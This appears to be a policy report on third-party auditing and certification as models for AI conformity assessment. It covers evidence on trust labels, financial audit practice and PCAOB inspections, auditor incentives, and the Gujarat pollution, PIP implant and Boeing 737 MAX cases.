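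Cost may be another obstacle. In NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce puts the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another commenter, the Certification Working Group, calls the costs modest compared with what companies spend on development. Both may be right, since an amount that is minor for a large vendor could bankrupt a start-up with five employees. NTIA lists ways to reduce the burden, such as a shared board to develop standards, audits that build on the vendor's own assessment, and tools that let auditors ask specific questions without receiving all the underlying data.

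### Do certificates raise people's trust?

In surveys, most people say they value outside checks. In the Swiss survey by Scharowski and colleagues, 81% preferred AI with a certification label to AI without one. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors (automated investment programs) said that certification was very important in choosing a financial adviser. These are stated preferences, which people can express without giving anything up. Experiments are more informative because they measure whether a certificate changes how people rate a particular system, but their results conflict.

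The Swiss participants each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust from 0 to 100, read about an existing Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. The effects on trust and willingness to use the systems were small to medium, ranging from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations. For hiring, willingness to use the system rose from 36 to 64.

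The study's design probably makes the label look more effective than it is. Every participant saw the label, so there was no control group, and because they rated the same system before and after seeing it, they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The foundation that owns the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards recruiting participants, although the researchers say it had no part in the design or analysis.

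de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by assigning people to groups at random. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional program that decides who gets an interview. Those who saw a label for trustworthy AI rated the program's competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and they were also more willing to use it. In a second experiment the same simple label raised the competence rating by about two points, and a more detailed label, which listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, raised it by 2.6. Both samples were young volunteers recruited largely through social media. That the same label had twice the effect the second time suggests that its true size is still quite uncertain.

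Tausch and colleagues found little evidence that certification increases trust in a robo-advisor. They registered their hypotheses in advance and asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an online bank, 392 of them with a robo-advisor and the rest with a human adviser. Some of the 392 were told nothing about the robo-advisor's quality, some read that it had been certified by TÜV, a testing organisation well known in Germany for car inspections, and some read that a mathematical proof guaranteed its results. Trust was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investment rose slightly, from about €51,700 with no information to €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but these differences were small enough to be chance. News that the investment had made or lost money affected trust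 much more, even though a single result is poor evidence of an adviser's skill.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 Swiss adults, representative by age and gender | The same people before and after learning of a label | Up 9.1 points out of 100 (high stakes) and 6.6 (low stakes) |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | 128 volunteers, mostly in Germany | Label or no label | Up 0.95 on a seven-point scale |
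| de Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | 232 volunteers, mostly in Germany | No label, simple label or detailed label | Up 2.06 (simple) and 2.63 (detailed) on a seven-point scale |
| Tausch and colleagues | 392 people in Germany (without the human-adviser group) | No information, certificate or mathematical proof | No significant effect |

(The figures for de Almeida and colleagues concern trust in the program's competence. Emotional trust rose somewhat less.)

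The certificate in the German experiment may have failed because of its wording. Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV had checked standards and processes, and that this did not ensure the program worked correctly. Perhaps people trust a certificate less when they are told what it covers. None of these studies tested this directly, but if it is right, a certificate that states its limits may win less confidence than a vague one. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes another theory, that labels help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy and do little at either extreme. But trust in the robo-advisor started near the middle of the scale, where this theory predicts an effect.

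Who issues the certification also seems to matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits Avin and colleagues' condition that auditing helps only if people trust the auditors, which would be a problem for a new profession of AI auditors unknown to the public. *In seal we trust?* also found that people understood seals for mathematical verification least and wanted that kind of verification most.

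All the experiments in the table measured people's answers about imagined situations. They also compared having a certificate with having none, but the dispute over conformity assessment is about who should issue it. None compared an outside auditor's certificate with a vendor's own declaration for the same program. So they can't establish that people would trust an independent verdict more than the arrangement the EU AI Act already provides.

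### Being trusted and deserving trust

A logo and a short explanation raised people's trust in MyJob, a system that didn't exist and that nobody had audited. A certificate can therefore increase trust in a system without making the system more likely to do what people rely on it to do. Conversely, the public may not believe a vendor's assessment of its own program even when the assessment is rigorous.

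Critics of certification worry that it can confer unearned credibility, and they have some evidence. Amtivo's *Britain's £5 Billion Trust Problem* reports a survey of 1,560 British adults, of whom 32% thought they recognised at least one of three trust marks that Amtivo had invented. Amtivo sells certification and benefits if people worry about fake marks, but the result is plausible. Some products also carry the CE marking without meeting EU standards, as Scharowski and colleagues point out, and high-risk AI systems will carry the same marking.

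Genuine marks can mislead as well. Tausch and colleagues recount a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that vouched for online shops' business and security practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, although the seal didn't cover product quality. Fairness is especially easy to misunderstand in this way. When Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label, 11 indicated that its security criterion covered what they had in mind, but only two felt the same about "fair user interaction". An applicant who sees a fairness certificate on the job-screening program may assume that it covers employment gaps, disability and age when the auditor only compared men and women.

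Knowles and Richards are more hopeful, arguing that organisations that try to earn the public's trust will have to become more trustworthy. But this works only if somebody can catch those that merely look trustworthy, and Knowles and Richards themselves say the public can't. Their optimism therefore depends on thorough auditors and severe penalties.

People's own experience can sometimes correct the impression a misleading certificate gives. In an experiment summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Before using it, they trusted a certified system slightly more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After using it, they judged it mainly by how reliable it had been, and unreliable systems disappointed them more if they were certified. Certification also had a benefit,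 because it led people to follow an unreliable system's correct advice more often. A rejected job applicant has no such experience to learn from, because she never finds out whether the program was right about her.

Certificates may also affect confidence in systems that don't have one. In a third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled AI system had less confidence in the competence of an unlabelled one. If audits are voluntary, this effect gives vendors a reason to commission them, but it also penalises a small company with a sound product and no money for an audit. As Scharowski and colleagues note, the public can't tell whether an unlabelled system failed its audit or never had one. Auditors could fix this by publishing failures as well as passes, though vendors with something to hide would then have more reason to avoid a voluntary audit.

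## How does external auditing work in finance?

The law requires a company listed on a US stock exchange to publish accounts every year that an outside accounting firm has audited. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) calls this system an "obvious referent" for checking AI, and the accounting firm PwC told NTIA that the system was the gold standard.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the vendor of the job-screening program is listed on a New York stock exchange. Its managers report 2025 revenue of $200 million, all from licences, and a profit of $20 million. These totals depend on many smaller claims, for example that the customers exist, that the company earned the fees in 2025 and not in 2026, and that it has recorded all its bills. The managers are responsible for these claims, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are right.

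A company's managers draw up its accounts under accounting standards, which specify, for example, how much of a three-year licence fee counts as revenue in the first year. The auditor then checks the accounts under auditing standards, which cover matters such as what evidence is enough to show that the licence is real. Without accounting standards, the auditor could find out what the company did but would have no basis for calling its profit figure right or wrong. NTIA explains that in the United States a private non-profit body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the accounting standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, writes the auditing standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, oversees both bodies.

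Auditors look for *material* errors, not every error. The US Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires the auditor to express materiality as a specific amount of money before planning the work. A common starting point is 5% of profit, which for the vendor is $1 million. The auditor must also set a lower limit for individual accounts, called *tolerable misstatement*, which here might be $600,000, because small errors can add up and some will go undetected. Sensitive items, such as payments to a firm owned by the chief executive's brother, can need an even lower threshold.

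The auditor then works out where errors are most likely. If sales staff earn bonuses on revenue and sign many contracts in the last week of December, licence revenue is more likely to be misstated than office rent. The vendor may have a control against this risk, such as a rule that nobody records a sale without a signed contract. The auditor checks whether staff followed the rule for a sample of sales. If they did, the auditor can rely on the control to some extent and test fewer transactions.

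Next come the transactions themselves. The auditor picks 100 licences worth $4 million in total, compares each with its contract, and writes to some of the customers directly to confirm what they owe. The vendor has recorded $8,000 too much revenue on these licences. If the rest contain errors at the same rate, the total is

$8,000 ÷ $4,000,000 × $200,000,000 = $400,000.

The auditor also looks through January payments and finds $300,000 of December bills that the vendor left out. Together the errors overstate profit by about $700,000, or 3.5%, which is below the $1 million threshold.

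Errors below the threshold can still be material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a very similar case, in which a company's managers and auditor accept errors that inflate its profit by 4% because they are under 5%. The bulletin rejects this reasoning. It accepts a percentage as a first step, but not as a substitute for analysing the circumstances. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of a loan agreement, raises the managers' bonuses or conceals a missed forecast. If stock market analysts expected the vendor to earn $19.5 million, the errors are probably material, because the correct profit is about $19.3 million. The $400,000 is also a rough estimate from 100 licences, and another $300,000 in undetected errors would bring the total to the threshold.

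The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and isn't a binding rule, but 25 years after its release, experts told an SEC advisory committee that it didn't need changing, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). Its flexibility can also help companies, as managers sometimes argue that an error well above 5% is immaterial because profit was unusually low that year.

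### What the auditor's opinion promises

The audit ends in one of four kinds of opinion. PCAOB's *AS 3101* covers the unqualified or "clean" opinion, and *AS 3105* covers the other three.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | When the vendor might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts present the company fairly in all material respects | It corrects the $700,000 of errors |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair "except for" a stated problem | The auditor can't get evidence about one foreign investment |
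| Adverse | The accounts do not present the company fairly | It counts every three-year fee as revenue at once and refuses to change |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | Its managers forbid the auditor to contact customers |

The SEC generally accepts annual accounts only with an unqualified opinion, so nearly all listed companies have one. The auditor therefore has most influence before publication, when managers must either correct an error or risk missing their filing deadline. Investors rarely learn about these corrections, so it is hard for them to judge how much an audit achieved.

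A clean report can still contain warnings. The auditor must add a paragraph if there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, and must usually describe any "critical audit matters", meaning material questions that required especially difficult judgement. The report also gives the year the audit firm began auditing the company.

An audit gives *reasonable* assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Auditors also do reviews, which are cheaper and give *limited* assurance. In a review, they question managers and look for figures that seem out of line, but they don't normally test controls or write to customers. In the US, quarterly accounts get a review and annual accounts get an audit. After an audit, the auditor states that the accounts are fair, whereas after a review the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest they need material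 changes.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave Enron clean audit opinions while Enron hid debts and inflated profits through partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. The consulting fees that ForHumanity blames were only part of the problem. In 1997, Andersen proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's reported profit of $105 million by $51 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen decided they were immaterial because they were small compared with Enron's profit in a normal year.

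Enron corrected several years of accounts in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

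Until 2002, American audit firms largely checked each other. Around the time of Enron's collapse, Deloitte reviewed the work of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, under this system and passed it. Congress replaced the system with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, days after WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen had also audited, went bankrupt in another accounting scandal. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and budget. The Act also requires managers to assess their companies' controls over financial reporting each year, and auditors of larger companies to give an opinion on those controls.

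Today an American auditor works within a set of supports, some of them much older than the Act:

| Support | How it works in the United States | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Listed companies must publish audited accounts | A company with something to hide skipping the audit |
| Separate standard-setters | FASB writes the accounting rules and the PCAOB the auditing rules | The company and its auditor agreeing on easy criteria |
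| Licensing | States license accountants, and firms that audit listed companies must register with the PCAOB | Incompetent auditors |
| Limits on other services | A firm may not keep the books, design the financial systems or value the assets of a company it audits | Auditors checking their own work or protecting consulting fees |
| Partner rotation | The partner in charge must hand over after five years | Friendship and habit |
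| Audit committee | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers dismissing an auditor who disagrees with them |
| Inspection | The PCAOB examines a selection of each firm's audits | Careless work that nobody outside the firm would see |
| Liability | Investors can sue, and the SEC and PCAOB can fine or ban auditors | Auditors who gain by looking away |

These supports depend on one another. A court can hardly find an auditor negligent without a standard of proper work, and an audit committee can't easily judge its auditor without inspection results. In 2025, PCAOB staff talked to more than 250 audit committee chairs about how they assess audit firms and use inspection reports (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Staff Issues Spotlight on 2025 Conversations with Audit Committee Chairs*, 2026).

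The independence rules still have gaps. Partner rotation replaces the partner but not the firm, so one firm can audit a company for decades. (The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, with some extensions.) Despite the limits on other services, the auditor can also give tax advice if the audit committee approves it.

### How often auditors fall short

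The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview staff. The most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that 46% of inspected audits had such a deficiency in 2023 and an estimated 39% did in 2024.

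The figure has since fallen sharply, to a final rate of 38% for 2024 and 23% for 2025, when inspectors examined parts of 780 audits, according to Jha (2026) in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The rate for the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients make up about 80% of the US stock market by value, fell from 20% to 8%. The next two firms had much higher rates, with BDO at 34% and Grant Thornton at 33%, according to Flook (2026) in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Faults were most common in audits of brokerage firms, where inspectors found them in 66% of the audits they inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

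An auditor who skips a test may still sign accurate accounts, so these rates don't mean that 23% of companies published wrong accounts. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than the inspected ones. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which presents the audit profession's side, adds that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The number of companies that later correct their accounts is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out errors nobody has found.

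The extent to which audits improved in 2025 is disputed because the PCAOB was under pressure. The House of Representatives voted that year to abolish it, but the Senate removed the proposal. The SEC then replaced all but one of its board members. Ellis (2026) reports in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* that the board also had a smaller budget, and calls it "defanged". According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement cases over audit work in 2025 before its chair left in July and only five afterwards. The earlier cases accounted for more than 98% of the year's fines in such cases.

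A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), argues that the PCAOB or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17%, and the odds that chance alone explains the drop to 8% are about 1 in 14,000. The four firms' reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Firms can challenge draft reports in private, and one explanation is that some did so successfully, though the post describes this as speculation.

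Other evidence is mixed. The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), so 8% looks less strange over a longer period. Jha's figures show that the eight or so mid-sized American firms that the PCAOB inspects annually improved even more, from 52% to 18%, although they have much less political influence than the Big Four. Foreign members of the global networks got slightly worse, from 24% to 26%. That would be odd if inspectors had become lenient with everyone, but it also suggests that no new auditing method spread through the networks worldwide. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, says the board is still trying to identify the causes.

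Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts to examine. This might let the PCAOB inspect more audits, but it would give firms some influence over where inspectors look, which they don't have now. The PCAOB would still have a useful threat, because it publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm hasn't fixed the problems within 12 months. In September, it did so for two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

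### Payment, fraud and the expectation gap

Despite these supports, the company still pays its auditor. The audit committee hires the audit firm, which protects the auditor from angry managers, but the directors are spending the company's money and can choose another firm next year. An auditor with a reputation for being difficult might lose business, and an experiment with environmental auditors in India suggests that payment by the audited company distorts reports.

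Fraud is harder to find than error. If a clerk enters the wrong amount, the ledger and the contract don't match. A fraudster forges the contract to match the ledger and may have an accomplice ready to answer the auditor's letter. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given its accounts clean opinions for years, while the *Financial Times* was publishing evidence that something was wrong. The audit did work in the end, because EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. Wirecard and Enron show that audits can miss enormous frauds, but not how much fraud there would be without audits. Some managers never attempt fraud because they expect an auditor to write to the bank, and nobody can count those cases.

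Auditors often respond to such scandals by saying that the public expects too much of an audit, a problem they call the *expectation gap*. Many people take a clean opinion to mean that a company is honest, well run and safe to invest in, when the auditor has only concluded that its accounts are fair in all material respects. A company can lose money every year and get a clean opinion if it reports the losses correctly. To narrow the gap, AS 3101 requires auditors to state that managers are responsible for the accounts and that the audit examined evidence "on a test basis".

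This defence has limits. The same report states that the auditor planned the work to find material misstatements, "whether due to error or fraud", so readers can reasonably expect auditors to look for fraud. When an inspector finds that a firm lacked the evidence for its opinion, the firm has failed to meet its own profession's standard, not just the public's expectations.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, makes a more basic criticism. He describes auditing as "an active process of making things auditable" (quoted in Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). An auditor can't directly observe whether a hospital is caring or a school teaches well, so the organisation creates procedures, targets and records that an auditor can check. Power argues that this does more to make organisations auditable than to improve them, and that staff may neglect valuable work that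 leaves no record. For example, an auditor could confirm that the vendor of the job-screening program logged every complaint and answered it within ten days, without anyone finding out whether the complaints were justified.

The PCAOB's deficiency rates are open to the same criticism. Inspectors rely heavily on working papers, so an audit firm could lower its rate by documenting its work more carefully without doing better work. PCAOB staff attribute the improvement in 2024 to larger firms training junior staff more, supervising them better and bringing teams together in person. Both explanations could be true. Power's argument is difficult to test because nobody measures the quality he cares about. Records also have some value of their own, since a company that has to keep a signed contract for every sale will find it harder to invent customers. But his argument is a good reason to ask what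 a certified organisation does differently, as well as whether it passed.

### What transfers to AI

Much of the structure around the auditor could transfer to AI. NTIA collected proposals for an oversight board like the PCAOB to train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another proposal would require listed companies to assess their own controls over AI every year and have an auditor check the assessment. NTIA considers the system in finance "relatively effective", but its effectiveness also depends on inspectors, liability and separate standard-setters. An AI law that required audits without these would be closer to the system that passed Arthur Andersen.

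The disclaimer of opinion would also be useful in AI evaluation. Under AS 3105, auditors should ordinarily refuse to give an opinion when the client significantly restricts their work. An AI evaluator who had two days with a model and no access to its training data could do the same, instead of publishing a favourable report with the restrictions in an appendix.

Materiality is harder to apply to AI systems. Financial errors are all measured in dollars, so the auditor could add $400,000 of excess revenue to $300,000 of missing bills and compare the total with the $1 million limit. Suppose the job-screening program's pass rate is three percentage points lower for women than for equally qualified men, and the program also marks down people with gaps in employment. These faults have no common unit, so they can't be added together, and there is no obvious total on which to base a 5% limit. The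 SEC's warning about percentages still applies, since an average difference of three points could hide a much larger one for women over fifty.

Financial auditors can also use records that the company doesn't control, such as its bank's record of its balance and its customers' records of what they owe. An evaluator checking whether a hiring program is fair must mostly rely on the vendor's data or run new tests, and the methods for doing so are less settled. Verma and colleagues contrast AI auditing with the standard tools and measures of financial auditing. The difference is one of degree, because accounts also involve many judgements, such as estimates of the likely cost of a lawsuit.

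Financial accounts cover a fixed period. Nothing the vendor does later will change its 2025 sales, though it may discover that it recorded them wrongly. Its AI system, however, can change the week after the evaluator leaves, or an employer may start using it for a different kind of job. An opinion on an AI system therefore needs to specify the version and use that it covers, and it may go out of date long before a year has passed.

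Financial auditing began without all the institutions that now support it. US law has required listed companies to have audits since the 1930s, but the SEC recognised FASB's standards only in 1973, and the PCAOB came almost thirty years later. PwC told NTIA that the system was "a child of crisis". Lawmakers therefore don't have to wait for perfect standards before requiring AI audits, although they should expect early audits to be weaker. However, accountants in the 1930s already had double-entry bookkeeping, a centuries-old method that records every transaction twice so that the two sides can be compared.

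Accountants would like to evaluate AI systems. *A new frontier*, published in the American profession's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, argues that they have the credibility and skills to do so, but concedes that no comprehensive framework sets out which criteria to use. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes audit software, describes the result as "scope negotiation". The vendor first considers its own risks and what it wants to guard against, which helps to determine the evaluation criteria, whereas a listed company has no such say over what counts as profit.

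## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

Financial auditors and notified bodies depend on fees from the companies they assess. A simple model shows when that dependence makes a dishonest verdict profitable, and which reforms weaken the incentive to give one.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose an outside firm tests the job-screening program and finds that it fails. If the firm reports the failure, the vendor will hire somebody else next year, and the firm will lose future fees worth R. If it passes the program anyway, it keeps R, but there is a probability q that somebody will discover the false pass. The firm would then lose L in damages, fines and other clients. On average, the false pass pays when

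R > q × L.

Say the future fees (R) are worth $200,000 and discovery would cost the firm $2 million (L). If q is 5%, the expected loss is $100,000, so the firm gains by lying. If q is 15%, the expected loss is $300,000, so the firm does better by telling the truth. The firm breaks even when q is R/L, or 10%.

Each reform in the table below changes one term and starts from the case where q is 5% and lying pays.

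| Reform | Term | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator picks the assessor and pays it from a common fund | R | Falls towards zero, because the vendor can't reward or punish the firm |
| A limit on how long a firm may keep a client | R | If the $200,000 stands for ten more years of work and the limit leaves two, R falls to $40,000 |
| A ban on selling the client other services | R | If $120,000 of it is expected consulting profit, R falls to $80,000 |
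| Random re-inspection | q | Rises to 15%, which makes the expected loss $300,000 |
| Heavier liability, or loss of the firm's licence | L | Rises to $5 million, which makes the expected loss $250,000 |

An outsider paid by the vendor may still have less reason to lie than the vendor does. The outsider's R is a stream of fees, while the vendor's is the profit from the program, which was $20 million a year in the accounting example. With q at 5%, L would have to exceed $400 million to outweigh even one year's profit. The AI Act's fine for a company of that size is at most €15 million, so most of the vendor's L would have to come from losing customers.

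In the model, the assessor knows the product fails and decides whether to say so. The model doesn't cover an assessor who misses a fault through carelessness or was never required to look for it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

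Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. For the plants in the experiment, a private firm visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports were worthless and barely read them, so q was probably close to zero, which would make qL too small to deter false reports even though L was large. The three-year limit didn't help much either, perhaps because a reputation for leniency also attracts new clients.

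Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (some $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. An audit firm that agrees on the result in advance also saves the cost of the tests, a further gain from lying that the model leaves out.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

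1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-inspectors' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

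Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent re-inspectors to plants under the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. The re-inspectors found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The gap was widest for particles in chimney smoke. Auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The re-inspectors found 59% of plants above the limit.

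The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. The incentives therefore seem to have changed the auditors' behaviour, rather than attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the re-inspectors.

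The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons for thinking the high readings were genuine.

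The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them, but the experiment tested that pool only together with random assignment and re-inspection. Without re-inspection, a plant could have bribed a centrally paid auditor. Even with re-inspection, auditors who weren't randomly assigned would have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency. There is some separate evidence that the bonuses had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. But anything else that changed at those plants at the start of the second year could also explain the jump.

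The reform looks affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it costs about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spend on pollution control, and brings $7,300 in benefits. Two years may be too short to tell whether re-inspectors would eventually collude with auditors.

### A notified body and the PIP breast implants

An assessor can also fail without intending to deceive. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants that carried the CE marking, and its notified body was the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), gives the history in a ruling on compensation. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed the approval three times, and certified the implant's design in March 2004. The design called for a medical silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many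 implants with an unapproved gel. TÜV's auditors kept visiting until 2009 without noticing. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later.

TÜV had to check the design file and the quality system, meaning PIP's procedures for making and checking implants. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that its job was not to test finished products and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted part of this defence in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine implants or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if evidence suggested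 that a device might break the rules.

The French courts then had to decide whether TÜV had such evidence. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found it in PIP's purchasing records, which TÜV's auditors had looked at. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but left the Nusil figures unchanged. They showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. The appeal court reasoned that this mismatch called for an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. TÜV could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered, much as a financial auditor writes to a company's customers.

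TÜV replied that the mismatch was far from obvious. It said an auditor would have had to pick one gel out of a long list of materials, calculate how much each type of implant needed and allow for existing stock, a check that made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion. This is a fair defence for overlooking one missing order in one month, but it is less convincing for a whole year without a delivery of the main ingredient. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been at fault.

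Compensation took much longer. A French court found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it two years later, so hundreds of women had to pay back damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation then overturned the appeal court's decision (Medical Xpress, 2018). In separate proceedings, the Aix court accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 others for lack of proof that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) puts the award at €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total.

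In 2023 the Cour de cassation annulled that award too, but left the finding of fault in place. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the warning sign dated from 2004. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the damages. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the Cour de cassation held again in 2024 that the certifier could be liable. By contrast, National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that every German court that had considered such a claim before the European ruling decided for TÜV.

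The penalty, L in the model, turned out to be large, but French and German judges disagreed, and the victims waited more than a decade. A certifier in 2004 could reasonably have expected to pay much less, or nothing, and a penalty that uncertain is a weak deterrent.

The PIP case is weaker evidence that it matters who pays the assessor. None of these rulings established that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its fees, and the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud. The same auditors, following the same procedure, might have missed the same gap in the records if a public fund had paid them. The case is better evidence that an outside assessor that announces its visits and mainly checks procedures can miss a fraud for years. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical-device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits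 but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

Manufacturers may still do part of the assessment when a regulator replaces the private assessor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners, but it delegates part of the work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required, according to Good Morning America. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees, known as authorised representatives, who did this work for the FAA.

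Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020). Investigators traced both crashes partly to MCAS, flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology added to an existing model. Boeing had done most of the risk assessment for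 software that the FAA certified.

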